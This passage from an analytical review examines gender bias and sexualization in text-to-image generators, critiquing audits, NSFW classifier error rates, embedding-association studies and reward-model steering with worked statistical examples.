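The explicitly cisgender prompts are a useful control because "transgender woman" adds a less common word to "woman" as well as changing the identity. Ungless and colleagues suggest that the "gender" in "cisgender" may itself trigger nudity. If so, the fairer comparison for trans people is with the explicitly cisgender prompts, 12% against 8%, a much smaller gap. The p-values are also calculated as if images from the same prompt were independent. A strict correction for comparing six identity groups with the unmarked prompts would lower the significance threshold to about 0.008, and the two-spirit result would narrowly miss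 significance.

Nudity can also mean different things in images of different groups. The generators often drew two-spirit people in an approximation of traditional Indigenous dress, so some bare torsos may reflect an ethnic stereotype more than a sexual one.

Blocked images probably bias the result in the other direction. Stable Diffusion replaced some possibly NSFW pictures with black squares, most often for "transgender" prompts but also for "A woman". The same prompt could produce three pictures and one black square, so the filter was screening images rather than prompts. It still missed some graphic pictures of genitalia. DALL·E 2 refused several prompts about a trans, transgender or cisgender person stroking a dog, but accepted the same request for a "man" or "woman".

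In the later study of beauty discussed above, Dinkar and colleagues report that images of non-binary people were more hypersexualized. That would fit these results, but the doubt about the direction of their comparisons still applies.

### Commercial generators in 2025 and 2026

The recent audits of commercial generators by Balestrio, Weinmann and colleagues, and Hammad and Sowah mostly measured how often women appear and how they look. None gives a sexualization rate for adults, so these audits don't show whether the newest products have a gap between women and men, or whether any such gap resembles Stable Diffusion's.

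Women in Weinmann and colleagues' images had less prominent faces than men. They also had stronger smiles and tilted their heads more, which earlier research links to subordination. The size of these differences varied between generators. Recording only whether a person smiled would have missed the difference in smiles, because everyone in DALL·E's images smiled and almost nobody in Midjourney's did. Balestrio noticed that women often wore visible make-up. The average apparent age was 26.5 in Gemini's images and 31.7 in GPT's, though Gemini also drew far more women.

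Scoring Balestrio's 3,200 images for sexualization would give a first estimate of the difference between women and men in two current products. The estimate for Gemini would be imprecise, because only 101 of its 1,600 images show men.

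## Gender bias in NSFW and "racy" image classifiers

Auditors usually score thousands of generated images with an automatic classifier. If the classifier flags ordinary pictures of women as sexual more often than ordinary pictures of men, the audit will show a gender gap even if the generator sexualizes women and men equally. Journalists and researchers have found this bias in several widely used classifiers.

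### How developers build the classifiers

An image classifier learns to predict a picture's category from examples that have already been sorted. NSFW Detector is an open model by Gant Laborde that Wolfe and colleagues used to score generated images. Its training images came from Alexander Kim's *NSFW Data Scraper*, according to *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024). The scraper downloads images from lists of web addresses, mostly Reddit forums. Each list is assigned to "porn", "hentai" (pornographic drawings), "sexy", "neutral" or "drawings", and nobody seems to have sorted the pictures one by one.

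Synced (2019) put the collection at over 220,000 images and gave bikinis and beach volleyball as examples of "sexy", alongside nude photos. A model that labels a volleyball player "sexy" may therefore be reproducing its training labels correctly. If the "sexy" forums mostly show women, a person's apparent gender would itself help the model predict the label. The scraper's description warns that the data are noisy. The model's package page, *NSFW Detection Machine Learning Model*, reports 93% accuracy for one version, but if the test images came from the same kind of source, that figure mainly measures how well the model reproduces the forums' sorting.

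An auditor must decide which classifier scores count as sexualized. Wolfe and colleagues counted an image if the model classified it as porn, sexy or hentai. Leu and colleagues tested a larger version of the model and counted only images with a porn score above 0.7. An image that scored 0.45 for porn and 0.50 for sexy would count in the first study but not in the second, so rates from the two are not comparable.

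The developers of NudeNet, another open tool, first trained it on 160,000 images that Yahoo's NSFW model had labelled automatically, and then on their own collection (Riccio, Curto and colleagues, 2024, *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*). Any bias in Yahoo's labels could therefore have passed into NudeNet. A companion tool, which locates exposed body parts, has separate labels for female and male breasts but a single label for bellies, according to its developer, notAI-tech. An auditor who uses it must decide, as with "topless", whether a bare male chest counts.

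Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell similar tools to businesses that moderate images. Some of these tools also rate "raciness", or how sexually suggestive a picture is.

### The Guardian's tests

Two journalists, Gianluca Mauro and Hilke Schellmann, ran hundreds of photographs through the three companies' tools for The Guardian's *'There Is No Standard'* (2023). The pictures showed women and men in underwear, exercising, or undergoing medical tests that involved partial nudity. These are the main results they published for individual photographs:

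| Photograph | Google | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical breast examination | highest raciness score | 82% confident it was explicitly sexual | "explicit nudity" |
| Pregnant belly | "very likely" racy | 90% confident it was sexually suggestive | not given |
| Two women in underwear | not given | 96% racy | not given |
| Two men in underwear | not given | 14% racy | not given |
| Mauro, bare-chested in long pants | not given | below 22% racy | not given |
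| Mauro wearing a bra | not given | 97% racy | not given |
| Mauro with a bra held beside him | not given | 99% racy | not given |

The photographs of Mauro are the most informative because they all show the same person. A bra raised the score even when nobody was wearing it, so Microsoft's tool was responding to the garment and not only to a woman's body. That could also explain much of the difference between the two underwear pictures. The response to bras would still affect a comparison of women with men, since mostly women wear them.

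The medical pictures show that the tools didn't account for context, but they are weaker evidence of gender bias. A breast examination involves nudity, so Amazon's label may be literally correct, and the article describes no matching examination of a man. Each percentage is the tool's confidence in its label for one picture, not an error rate, and the article doesn't report how often the tool wrongly flagged women or men across the whole set.

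Mauro also posted the two underwear pictures on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. In one hour, the picture of women got eight views and the picture of men got 655. This is consistent with the journalists' suspicion that the platform restricts pictures with high raciness scores, but two posts can differ in reach for many reasons.

Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said the company's initial results did not suggest that false positives were disproportionately common for women. The article reports no Microsoft figures that would let readers check this. A Google spokesperson called the problem complex and said the company was still improving its classifiers. Amazon replied that its tool returns labels for human moderators to evaluate and doesn't decide what is appropriate. An audit that counts only Amazon's labels therefore doesn't measure the moderators' decisions.

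Margaret Mitchell, then chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, speculated that straight men had labelled much of the training data and had seen exercise as fitness in men but as racy in women. She also told The Guardian that labellers from more conservative cultures could have produced the same pattern.

### Errors on ordinary photographs and on art

Leu and colleagues measured the error rates that the newspaper lacked, though for research tools rather than commercial ones. They tested three classifiers on two photo collections that they considered free of NSFW images, so they counted every flag as a false positive. One collection, Conceptual Captions, contains pictures from across the web, and the other, MSCOCO, mostly shows everyday scenes. Together they had 7,648 pictures of women and 15,086 of men.

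| False positive rate | Conceptual Captions, women | Conceptual Captions, men | MSCOCO, women | MSCOCO, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW Detector (larger version) | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| LAION's classifier | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

LAION's classifier and the safety checker both work on CLIP embeddings, which is a separate problem when the generator being tested also uses CLIP. NSFW Detector's errors were several times more common for women, but the difference was about one percentage point, so false positives at that threshold could not produce a large gap. The rates would probably be higher under Wolfe and colleagues' rule, which also counts "sexy".

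Some of the difference may not be error, because the photographs of women and men were not matched for clothing or pose, and web pictures of women may be more suggestive on average even when none is pornographic. Saliency maps give more direct evidence of bias. In one photograph, LAION's classifier responded mainly to a woman's face, although the man beside her was much more exposed. The few men the tools flagged often had features associated with femininity. These are selected examples, but they suggest that the tools partly detect femininity.

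Error rates also varied with skin tone and age. NSFW Detector wrongly flagged 0.7% of the people with lighter skin in Conceptual Captions and 0.1% of those with darker skin. It flagged children slightly more often than adults, and many of the children the three tools flagged were babies without clothes or in diapers.

Riccio and colleagues came closer to holding undress constant by testing three classifiers on 3,173 artworks tagged as female or male nudes, all of which they counted as safe. NudeNet wrongly flagged 8.3% of the female nudes and 5.5% of the male ones, and Private Detector, from the dating company Bumble, flagged 7.7% and 4.5%. Yahoo's OpenNSFW2 flagged both at a similar and much higher rate, 35.0% and 35.7%. All three agreed on only 63% of the artworks. The classifiers caught between 72% and 96% of a set of pornographic images from Reddit.

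It is unclear whether the gender difference has narrowed since. Doh and colleagues still used Laborde's detector in their 2026 study of Stable Diffusion, and cited the newspaper's findings as a reason for caution. *What counts as harm?* (2026) tested commercial tools on 100 thumbnails from pornographic videos and found that they flagged guns as violent but missed strangulation. The study did not compare the tools' error rates for women and men.

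### How unequal errors create a gap

Let π be the true share of sexualized images, *s* the classifier's sensitivity and *f* its false positive rate. The classifier flags a share *s* of the sexualized images and a share *f* of all the others, so the observed rate *o* is

$$o = s\,\pi + f\,(1 - \pi)$$

Suppose a generator sexualizes 10% of women and 10% of men. The classifier has a sensitivity of 90% for both, but a false positive rate of 15% for women and 3% for men. Out of 1,000 images of each:

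| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Sexualized images | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged correctly | 90 | 90 |
| Other images | 900 | 900 |
| Flagged wrongly | 135 | 27 |
| Observed rate | 22.5% | 11.7% |

The audit would report a gap of 10.8 points and a ratio of 1.9, even though the generator has no bias. Generating more images would make this wrong result look more certain, because the confidence interval around it would narrow.

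An auditor who knows both error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

$$\pi = \frac{o - f}{s - f}$$

This gives a corrected rate of (0.225 − 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.15) = 0.10 for women and (0.117 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) = 0.10 for men. The correction needs separate error rates for each gender. If the auditor used the average false positive rate of 9% for everyone, the corrected rates would be 16.7% for women and 3.3% for men, and the false gap would grow to 13.3 percentage points.

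Errors that are equally common for both genders instead shrink the observed gap to (*s* − *f*) times the true gap. A classifier can therefore exaggerate or hide a gender gap, and its overall accuracy isn't enough to tell which.

The more common sexualized images are, the more missed images matter relative to false positives. Such images are common on CivitAI, a site where people share generated images and custom models. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) reports that 85.44% of the site's images of women and 73.66% of its images of men had a rating above the safest level. CivitAI assigns these ratings with Amazon's tool, open-source classifiers and manual review. According to the study, such classifiers are more likely to misclassify women.

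By the formula, if the true rate were 73.66% for both genders, and the tools missed nothing and never wrongly flagged a man, they would have to flag about 45% of the harmless images of women to produce the whole gap. If the true rate were 50%, a difference of 24 percentage points between the false positive rates would be enough. Classifier bias alone could therefore explain the gap, but only if the bias were large. Even without classifier bias, the gap would not measure the generators' behaviour alone, because CivitAI's users chose what to ask for.

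### Two human raters and a classifier

Wolfe and colleagues checked NSFW Detector against human judgment on 200 images generated by VQGAN-CLIP. Half came from the prompt "an 18 year old girl" and half from "an 18 year old boy". Two of the researchers labelled every image as sexualized or not before they saw the classifier's results.

| | Female images | Male images | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
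| Classifier | 47% | 3% | 44 points | 15.7 |
| First rater | 75% | 9% | 66 points | 8.3 |
| Second rater | 88% | 12% | 76 points | 7.3 |

The classifier understated the gender difference relative to the raters (44 points versus their average of 71) but overstated the ratio (about 16 versus about 8). The understated difference is the firmer result, because the classifier flagged at least 28 fewer female images than either rater. The ratio is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 49, because the classifier flagged only three male images. If it had flagged six, the ratio would have been 7.8, in line with the raters'.

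The paper does not report how the labels overlapped, but the overlap can be calculated from its agreement scores. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely sets of ratings vary together, was 0.79 between the classifier and the first rater and 0.73 between the classifier and the second. If these scores cover all 200 yes-or-no labels, the first rater must have flagged 49 of the classifier's 50 images and the second rater all 50, so the classifier made almost no false positives by the raters' standard. Its sensitivity, the share of rater-flagged images it also flagged, was between 53% and 63% for female images and between 22% and 33% for male ones. That difference could easily be chance, because the raters flagged only 9 to 12 male images.

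*'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* relies on this check to defend its use of NSFW Detector, arguing that a tool that misses sexualized images doesn't undermine a finding of sexualization. This is a fair response to the concern that the tool inflates rates in general, but it doesn't settle whether the tool wrongly flags women more often than men. The check included very few harmless images of women, 25 by the first rater's count and 12 by the second's. Even with no false positives, the true false-positive rate for women could be as high as about 14% with 25 images, or about 26% with 12.

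The result may also not hold for other generators. VQGAN-CLIP often distorts faces and backgrounds, and a classifier trained on web images may miss sexual content in these distorted images that it would catch in realistic ones. Realistic images of women in ordinary clothes could also trigger false positives that this test was unlikely to reveal.

### Why human labels are not neutral

The raters' labels are an imperfect ground truth because the raters differed by 13 points on the female images and used a broader definition of "sexualized" than the classifier's. Their criteria included framing that leaves out the face and scenes with sexual connotations, such as lying on a bed with skin visible, while the classifier's description of "sexy" mentions only sexually explicit images. Some of the classifier's apparent misses therefore come from this difference in definitions.

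The two raters also belonged to the team that expected to find more sexualization of girls and women. Nothing suggests that they labelled unfairly, and a difference of 66 or 76 points is too large for small slips to explain. But expectations matter most in borderline pictures, and raters can usually see whether a picture shows a woman or a man. If they share the bias that Mitchell suspected in commercial labellers, they will see a bare midriff as suggestive on a woman but athletic on a man. Checking a classifier against their labels would then fail to reveal the same bias in the classifier. Outside raters would have no stake in the result, but they may also judge women and men by different standards.

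### Validating a classifier separately for women and men

The most direct remedy is to have people check a sample of images from the generator under test, separately for women and men. Random samples are inefficient when sexualized images are rare, since a sample of 200 contains only about 20 sexualized images if the true rate is 10%. A better method is to check some images that the classifier flagged and some that it didn't, then weight the results by the total number of flagged and unflagged images.

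In the worked example, the classifier flags 22.5% of the women's images, and 40% of those are truly sexualized. Among the 77.5% that it passes, about 1.3% are. The estimate for women is

$$0.225 \times 0.40 + 0.775 \times 0.013 \approx 0.10$$

The same calculation for men also gives 10%, so the false gap disappears. The auditor does not need to estimate sensitivity or the false positive rate separately, but does need a large sample of unflagged images. If raters check only 100 of them and happen to find three sexualized images instead of one, the estimate for women rises by about 1.6 percentage points.

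Matched photographs can reveal a tool's bias before researchers use it to study other images. *Gender bias in image labeling systems* (Lockhart, 2020) describes a test of Google's, Microsoft's and Amazon's labelling tools on official portraits of members of the US Congress, who share an occupation and pose similarly. All three tools labelled some of the women "girl", and none labelled a man "boy". The tools also found more children and girls in pictures that Democratic politicians posted on Twitter than in those Republicans posted. That result could be false, because more of the Democrats were women, whom the tools sometimes label "girl". An audit of sexualization could use the same approach with photographs of women and men in equivalent sportswear, swimwear and office clothes. Portraits alone would not be enough, since a tool can label women's and men's faces alike but their bodies differently.

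Running several classifiers helps if their mistakes are independent. NudeNet and OpenNSFW2 are a poor pair because one learned from the other's labels. Agreement between tools from separate sources is more reassuring, but all of them may have learned from web pictures that sexualize women. The auditor should report each tool's rate separately at several thresholds, since lowering the threshold catches more sexualized images but also flags more harmless ones, possibly at different rates for women and men.

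Raters should not know the hypothesis, the prompt or the classifier's score, and they should see women and men in random order. Raters can see gender in most pictures, but an auditor can measure its influence by including pairs of images with the same pose, framing and amount of visible skin, one of a woman and one of a man. If raters consistently call the woman sexualized and the man not, the auditor should report that difference next to the gender gap. It may reflect the raters' bias or a real difference in what the pose means for women and men, and the auditor can't separate the two using the ratings alone.

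## Whether associations in embeddings predict sexualized images

Embedding tests have found that CLIP associates women with sex, and audits have found that some generators built on CLIP sexualize women. An embedding test takes much less work than generating and rating thousands of pictures, so it would be useful if it could predict what a generator will produce. To find out, researchers would need to measure, for many encoders, both the association *a* (for example, how much closer the encoder places women than men to sexual phrases) and the gender gap *g* in images from a generator that uses the encoder. The test predicts sexualized images if generators whose encoders have a larger *a* tend to have a larger *g*.

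Three claims about an encoder and its generator are easily confused, but they need different evidence. Testing one encoder and one generator is enough to show that both are biased. Showing that their biases are correlated across models requires many such pairs. Showing that the encoder's bias causes the generator's requires changing the encoder and checking whether the images change.

Wolfe and colleagues conclude that CLIP's biases "propagate to downstream applications". This is plausible for their captioning system, which chooses phrases by CLIP's cosine similarities, but they compared only two image generators. A classifier flagged 47% of VQGAN-CLIP's images for "an 18 year old girl" and 42% of Stable Diffusion's. The CLIP model in VQGAN-CLIP, ViT-B/32, had the larger effect for strong anger in the emotion test, while the one in Stable Diffusion, ViT-L/14, had the larger effect for medicine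 in the professions test. Only the emotion test therefore ranks the generators in the same order as the classifier, and neither result means much because the generators differ in almost everything else too. The experiment shows that both CLIP and the generators are biased, but it can't show that the two biases are correlated.

### What passes from CLIP to the generator

Wolfe and colleagues' association tests compare photographs with phrases, so they use both of CLIP's encoders. VQGAN-CLIP also uses both, comparing its image with the prompt at every step. Stable Diffusion uses only the text encoder to guide image generation. If CLIP places a photograph of a woman in a bra far from the word "angry", that distance doesn't affect how Stable Diffusion generates an image of a woman. The two encoders were trained together, so the text encoder may have learned related associations, but detecting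 them would require testing the text embeddings.

An association score for images and text is a poor substitute for a score for text alone. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* reports association tests with several combinations of images and text. CLIP models tended to associate older people with pleasant things when the tests used only images, but younger people when they used only text. Associations between women and sexual content could also reverse between image-only and text-only tests.

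The result also depends on which concepts are tested. In ViT-L/14, the effect was significant for medicine and business but not for anger or sadness, so an auditor of Stable Diffusion who ran only the emotion test would have found no significant bias.

The encoder's associations may not carry over to the images because the U-Net, the part of Stable Diffusion that makes the image, is trained after the encoder, on its own pictures. If the encoder places "woman" close to "lingerie" but nearly all the training pictures with "woman" in the caption show women in coats, the U-Net can learn to draw coats for "woman" and lingerie for "lingerie", as long as the two words have distinguishable embeddings. The U-Net can also learn to draw women undressed from its training pictures, even if the encoder is unbiased. The encoder's associations probably matter most for prompts with few similar training captions,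 where the U-Net has to rely on nearby embeddings.

Settings can also change the result. Stable Diffusion normally uses a technique called classifier-free guidance, which makes the image follow the prompt more closely. At each step, the U-Net predicts the noise once with the prompt and once without it, and the system exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \hat{\epsilon}(x) + w\,[\hat{\epsilon}(x, \text{prompt}) - \hat{\epsilon}(x)]$$

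With *w* = 1, the system uses the prediction made with the prompt. Users often choose a value around 7.5. If the prompt "a woman" shifts the prediction slightly towards bare skin, a higher *w* enlarges that shift, so the same encoder and U-Net may produce different gender gaps at different values of *w*. Fine-tuning can also change the gap, and a safety filter can hide part of it.

### Transfer studies from 2025

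Three studies from 2025 do not supply the missing correlation between associations in embeddings and sexualized images, although they seem to at first. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data* compares whole models, which is the right unit, and applies 26 association tests to each of 131 CLIP models, for 3,406 results. The training dataset predicted the effect sizes, while architecture, model size and dataset size had no significant effect. Models trained on data that a neural network had selected for quality had effect sizes about 0.6 higher than models trained on Conceptual 12M, whose curators replaced names with a generic "person" token.

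But the tests in that study measured whether models associate groups with pleasant or unpleasant things, not with sex. The "downstream performance" in its title is accuracy on 35 image classification and retrieval tasks. More accurate models associated women less strongly with pleasantness, relative to men, both in tests that compared images of people with text (*r* = −0.51) and in text-only tests (*r* = −0.27). These correlations don't show whether the models' output was biased.

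In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) measured biased output. In one experiment, they took 1,000 face images from one group, such as Black women, and scored how much closer each face lay to 25 very positive words than to 25 very negative ones. For each face, the model then retrieved the 500 closest sentences from a collection built on about 20,000 words, and the researchers averaged people's pleasantness ratings of the words those sentences were built on. They calculated the rank correlation between the two scores across the faces. Over 114 such analyses, with two CLIP models and BLIP-2, the average correlation was 0.83.

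This correlation is high, but it is close to what one should expect, because the score for each face and the sentences retrieved for it both come from the same model's cosines. Ghate and colleagues argue that the relationship isn't trivial because it varies by group, falling to 0.51 for Asian men in one experiment with BLIP-2. But even a perfect correlation would apply only to systems that act directly on the cosines, such as image search. They use "text-to-image" to mean finding existing pictures, and they leave the generation of new ones to future work. They also acknowledge that their design doesn't fully establish causation.

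Of the three groups, only Girrbach and colleagues examined generated images. For thousands of social categories, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they found the LAION-400M captions containing the word and calculated how often the matching pictures showed women rather than men. They then measured how much closer CLIP placed each word to images of women than to images of men. Finally, they prompted Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 with "a picture of a" followed by each category, aiming for 100 usable images per category from each version, and counted the women. Their finding that the data could predict 60–70% of gender bias comes from these comparisons. The data explained 57% to 71% of the variance for CLIP, depending on which photographs represented women and men, and 63% to 64% for Stable Diffusion.

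These results make a correlation between an encoder's bias and a generator's harder to interpret. In this study, bias in both CLIP and Stable Diffusion correlated with the data at about 0.80. If the data were the only thing linking them, the two models' biases would still correlate at about 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64 across categories. A researcher could take that correlation as evidence that CLIP's bias caused Stable Diffusion's, even if the U-Net had learned its bias entirely from the pictures. The study also compares categories within a model. Drawing more women for "nurse" than for "sailor" doesn't show whether Stable Diffusion would sexualize more of them with a different encoder.

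| Study | What it compared | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data* | 131 CLIP models | Accuracy in classification and retrieval | Gender test: *r* = −0.51 and −0.27 |
| Ghate and colleagues | Images or texts within each model | Pleasantness or social group of search results | Average rank correlation 0.83 |
| Girrbach and colleagues | Social categories within each model | Gender that CLIP associates with a category, or that Stable Diffusion draws | 57–71% of variance explained for CLIP, 63–64% for Stable Diffusion |

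None of the three measured sexualization.

### Language models without a reliable link

Language model researchers have studied a similar question for longer, calling bias in the embeddings "intrinsic" and bias in an application "extrinsic". In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested the link between the two, using the word-embedding test that the EAT is based on. They made embeddings more or less biased by rebalancing the training text or by moving words closer together or further apart. They then froze the embeddings, trained new models on top of them to detect hate speech or work out whom a pronoun refers to, and measured how the models' errors differed between groups.

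Across hundreds of trained models, they found no reliable correlation. A few combinations of task, language and method produced a moderately high correlation, but most produced none or a negative one. Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) later compared 19 more advanced language models in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*. They found that the two kinds of measure don't necessarily correlate, even after correcting for mismatches between them and noise in the test data. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) reports that many intrinsic measures are also incompatible with one another.

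*Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) found an exception. Once it matched the kind of bias that each pair of measures captured, intrinsic scores correlated with bias in the pronoun task, though still not in hate speech detection, and the paper couldn't explain the difference. This suggests that measures for image generators should also be matched by kind of bias. For example, a test of whether CLIP links women to sexual phrases is more likely to predict nudity in the output than a test about anger.

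Ghate and colleagues attribute the conflict with their own results to the earlier studies having trained models further for each task, which can introduce new associations. That seems right, and it suggests that how well associations predict sexualized images depends on the generator. VQGAN-CLIP uses CLIP's cosine similarities directly, without further training, as image search does. In Stable Diffusion, as in Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' experiment, a new network learns from its own data on top of frozen embeddings. CLIP's associations should therefore predict VQGAN-CLIP's output better than Stable Diffusion's, although nobody seems to have tested this.

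### What happens when researchers change the text embeddings

Some studies of generators intervene on the text embeddings instead of only measuring correlations. Wang and Specia (2024) argue in *MoESD* that gender bias is already present in the generator's text encoder. *LightFair* (2025) tests whether changing that encoder reduces bias. For each of 80 occupations, it measures whether CLIP places the occupation's text closer to images of men or of women, then generates 500 images. Occupations with a larger imbalance in the embeddings tended to have a larger gender imbalance in the images.

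*LightFair* retrains the text encoder so that an occupation such as "CEO" is equally far from images of men and women. It leaves the image network unchanged and uses the new encoder only in the later steps of generation. With this encoder, Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated a more even mix of women and men. This is the closest existing evidence that the encoder has a causal effect on the images, but it concerns how often women appear, not how they are depicted. It also doesn't establish that the encoder caused the imbalance, only that changing the encoder can reduce it. Adding "female" to the prompt would also change the CEO's gender, but the absence of that word didn't cause the model to generate men more often.

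The image network may add bias of its own. *LightFair* reports, based on six occupations, that this network amplifies the encoder's bias. The evidence for amplification is weak because the paper compares differences between text embeddings with differences between image embeddings, and the two may not be on the same scale. *Generated Bias* (Mandal, Leavy and Little, 2024) used separate measures for the diffusion stage and the whole text-to-image conversion, and also concluded that diffusion contributes to gender bias.

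Image generators increasingly use language models to process the prompt (*GRAN-TED*, 2025). *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) compared four such generators with four that use older text encoders, and found more demographic skew in those using language models. The groups also differ in training data and image networks, so the comparison can't show that the language models caused the difference.

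Park and colleagues' other experiments are more informative. Many of these systems give the language model a standing instruction, called a system prompt, about how to interpret requests. Removing it weakened the gender associations in the text embeddings and reduced demographic bias, even though the image network stayed the same. This shows that part of the bias can enter before image generation begins, and that an auditor of these systems has to test the embeddings with the system prompt in place. Park and colleagues also decoded the embeddings back into words, and these words matched the demographic traits in the images 64% of the time. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how often they would match by chance. For gender alone, if both the words and the images were male 70% of the time, they would agree 58% of the time by chance.

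### The missing experiment

To test whether the encoder affects sexualization, researchers would have to swap the encoder, keep everything else the same, and measure the gender gap. This would take the least compute with VQGAN-CLIP, which can work with different CLIP models without retraining. Researchers could keep VQGAN fixed and run the same adult prompts and random seeds with each of the nine CLIP models from the emotion test. With nine models, a correlation would have to be about 0.67 or higher to be statistically significant, so a larger set would be better. Using models with the same architecture but different training data would also help keep differences in how each image encoder guides image generation from distorting the result.

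Stable Diffusion is harder because its U-Net has learned to read the output of one particular encoder, and another encoder's numbers would be close to gibberish to it. The experiment would therefore have to train a new generator for each encoder:

1. Choose text encoders of the same size and architecture that trained on different datasets, since the dataset seems to account for most of the known variation in bias.
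2. Before generating anything, measure how much closer each encoder places phrases about women than phrases about men to sexual phrases.
3. Train one generator per encoder, with the same image network, starting weights, pictures and captions.
4. Generate images of adult women and men from neutral counterfactual prompts, with the safety filter off, and have people who don't know which encoder produced each image rate them.
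5. Check whether the gender gap rises with the association measured in step 2.

About 10 encoders would give an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.8, but a correlation of 0.5 would require about 29. Training that many generators is expensive, though small ones might be enough. Researchers would also need to train several generators with the same encoder, each with the training data in a different random order, to separate the encoder's effect from ordinary variation between training runs.

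Even a clear correlation could have another explanation, because an encoder trained on different data may also represent prompts more accurately, which changes the images in other ways. Park and colleagues found that bias and faithfulness to the prompt tended to rise together. A stronger design would also use Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' method to make two altered copies of each encoder, one with a stronger association between women and sex and one with a weaker association. If the copies are otherwise equally good, any difference in the gender gap between them must come from the association.

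*A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) shows that it is feasible to compare text encoders by the images generated with them. It tests CLIP, T5 and several language models as encoders and scores how well the images match the prompts. Rating its images of people for sexualization would be an easy start, but the encoders range from 354 million to 9 billion parameters, so it would be hard to attribute any difference to associations in their embeddings.

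Researchers could also vary the U-Net's training pictures to compare their influence with the encoder's. The gender gaps in this example are invented:

| U-Net's training pictures | Encoder with a weak association | Encoder with a strong association |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 10 points | 14 points |
| Without sexualized pictures | 2 points | 3 points |

Here, swapping the encoder changes the gap by 4 points when the pictures are unfiltered. Removing the sexualized pictures changes it by 8 to 11 points, and the encoder then makes little difference. A developer with these results would start by filtering the pictures. If changing only the encoder had instead cut the gap from 14 points to 4, the developer would do better to start by correcting the text embeddings.

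## Reward models that push generated images toward sexualization

Researchers have not yet swapped text encoders to see whether the images change, but they have run a comparable experiment on reward models. A reward model scores a generated image, usually together with its prompt, for quality or for how much people would like it. Developers use the scores to filter training images, fine-tune a generator to produce higher-scoring images, pick the best of several outputs, and compare finished generators. If a reward model gives sexualized images of women higher scores, it can change what a generator learns and which images users see. An evaluation using the same reward model would then score the change as an improvement.

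### How reward models learn preferences

PickScore comes from Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, who built a web app where people typed their own prompts and chose between generated images. They then trained a scoring model based on CLIP to predict the choices. If two images for the same prompt score *s*₁ and *s*₂, the predicted chance that the user prefers the first is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2}}$$

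Suppose users who ask for sexual images pick the more revealing of two images 80% of the time. To predict these choices, a reward model has to score the revealing image higher by ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.4. PickScore also takes the prompt into account, so it could learn to favor revealing images only when the prompt is sexual. But it will learn that distinction only if the data include enough ordinary prompts for which users chose differently.

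Other reward models learned from different people:

| Reward model | Built on | Whose judgments it learned | Uses the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | CLIP | Users of a web app, choosing between images for their own prompts | Yes |
| HPS, version 2 | CLIP | Annotators who ranked images from ten generators | Yes |
| ImageReward | BLIP, another vision-language model | Annotators who rated faithfulness to the prompt, realism and harmlessness, then ranked the images | Yes |
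| LAION aesthetic score | CLIP | Voters on a photography contest site, and about 300 AI enthusiasts | No |

The prompts for HPS and ImageReward came from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts that people gave to Stable Diffusion. *Descriptions of women are longer than that of men* (2024) describes these people as a specific community of early adopters. The developers of HPS had a language model edit the prompts to reduce bias.

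Developers used the LAION score to select training images for early versions of Stable Diffusion. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) found that images scoring above 6.5 out of 10, a common cutoff for high quality, had captions with "woman" or "women" more often than chance would predict, and captions mentioning men less often. They interpret this as a male gaze, but the captions show only that the score favours pictures of women, not sexualized ones in particular. In a collection of paintings, 3 of 1,923 nudes reached 6.5, compared with 693 of 14,112 portraits. This counts against a general preference for nudity, though the result may not hold for photographs.

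### Changing only the starting noise

Abdel Magid and colleagues tested what happens when a reward model steers a generator. They used a method called ReNO, which changes neither the prompt nor the generator's weights:

1. Draw random noise and generate an image from it.
2. Score the image with the reward model.
3. Calculate how a small change to each number in the noise would affect the score, and adjust the noise to raise it.
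4. Generate a new image from the adjusted noise, and repeat for 100 rounds.
5. Compare the optimized image with the first one.

In symbols, with noise *ε*, prompt *p*, generator *G* and reward *R*, each round computes

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = \varepsilon_t + \eta\,\nabla_{\varepsilon_t}\big[K(\varepsilon_t) + \lambda R(G(\varepsilon_t, p), p)\big]$$

Here *η* sets the step size, *λ* weights the reward, and *K* keeps the noise close to ordinary random noise. VQGAN-CLIP steers images in a similar way, with CLIP's cosine similarity as the reward.

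The prompts combined two genders, six racial or ethnic groups and 35 activities or settings, as in "full body photo of a Black male riding a bike". Some prompts left out the race, the activity or both, making 504 prompts in total. The generators were SDXL-Turbo, SD-Turbo and a version of PixArt-α, all of which make an image in a single step. Abdel Magid and colleagues steered each generator with the four reward models in the table and with plain CLIP.

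One reward served as a control and was not trained on any data. It measures only how much fine detail an image contains, so any sexualization it causes comes from the optimization itself and not from anyone's preferences.

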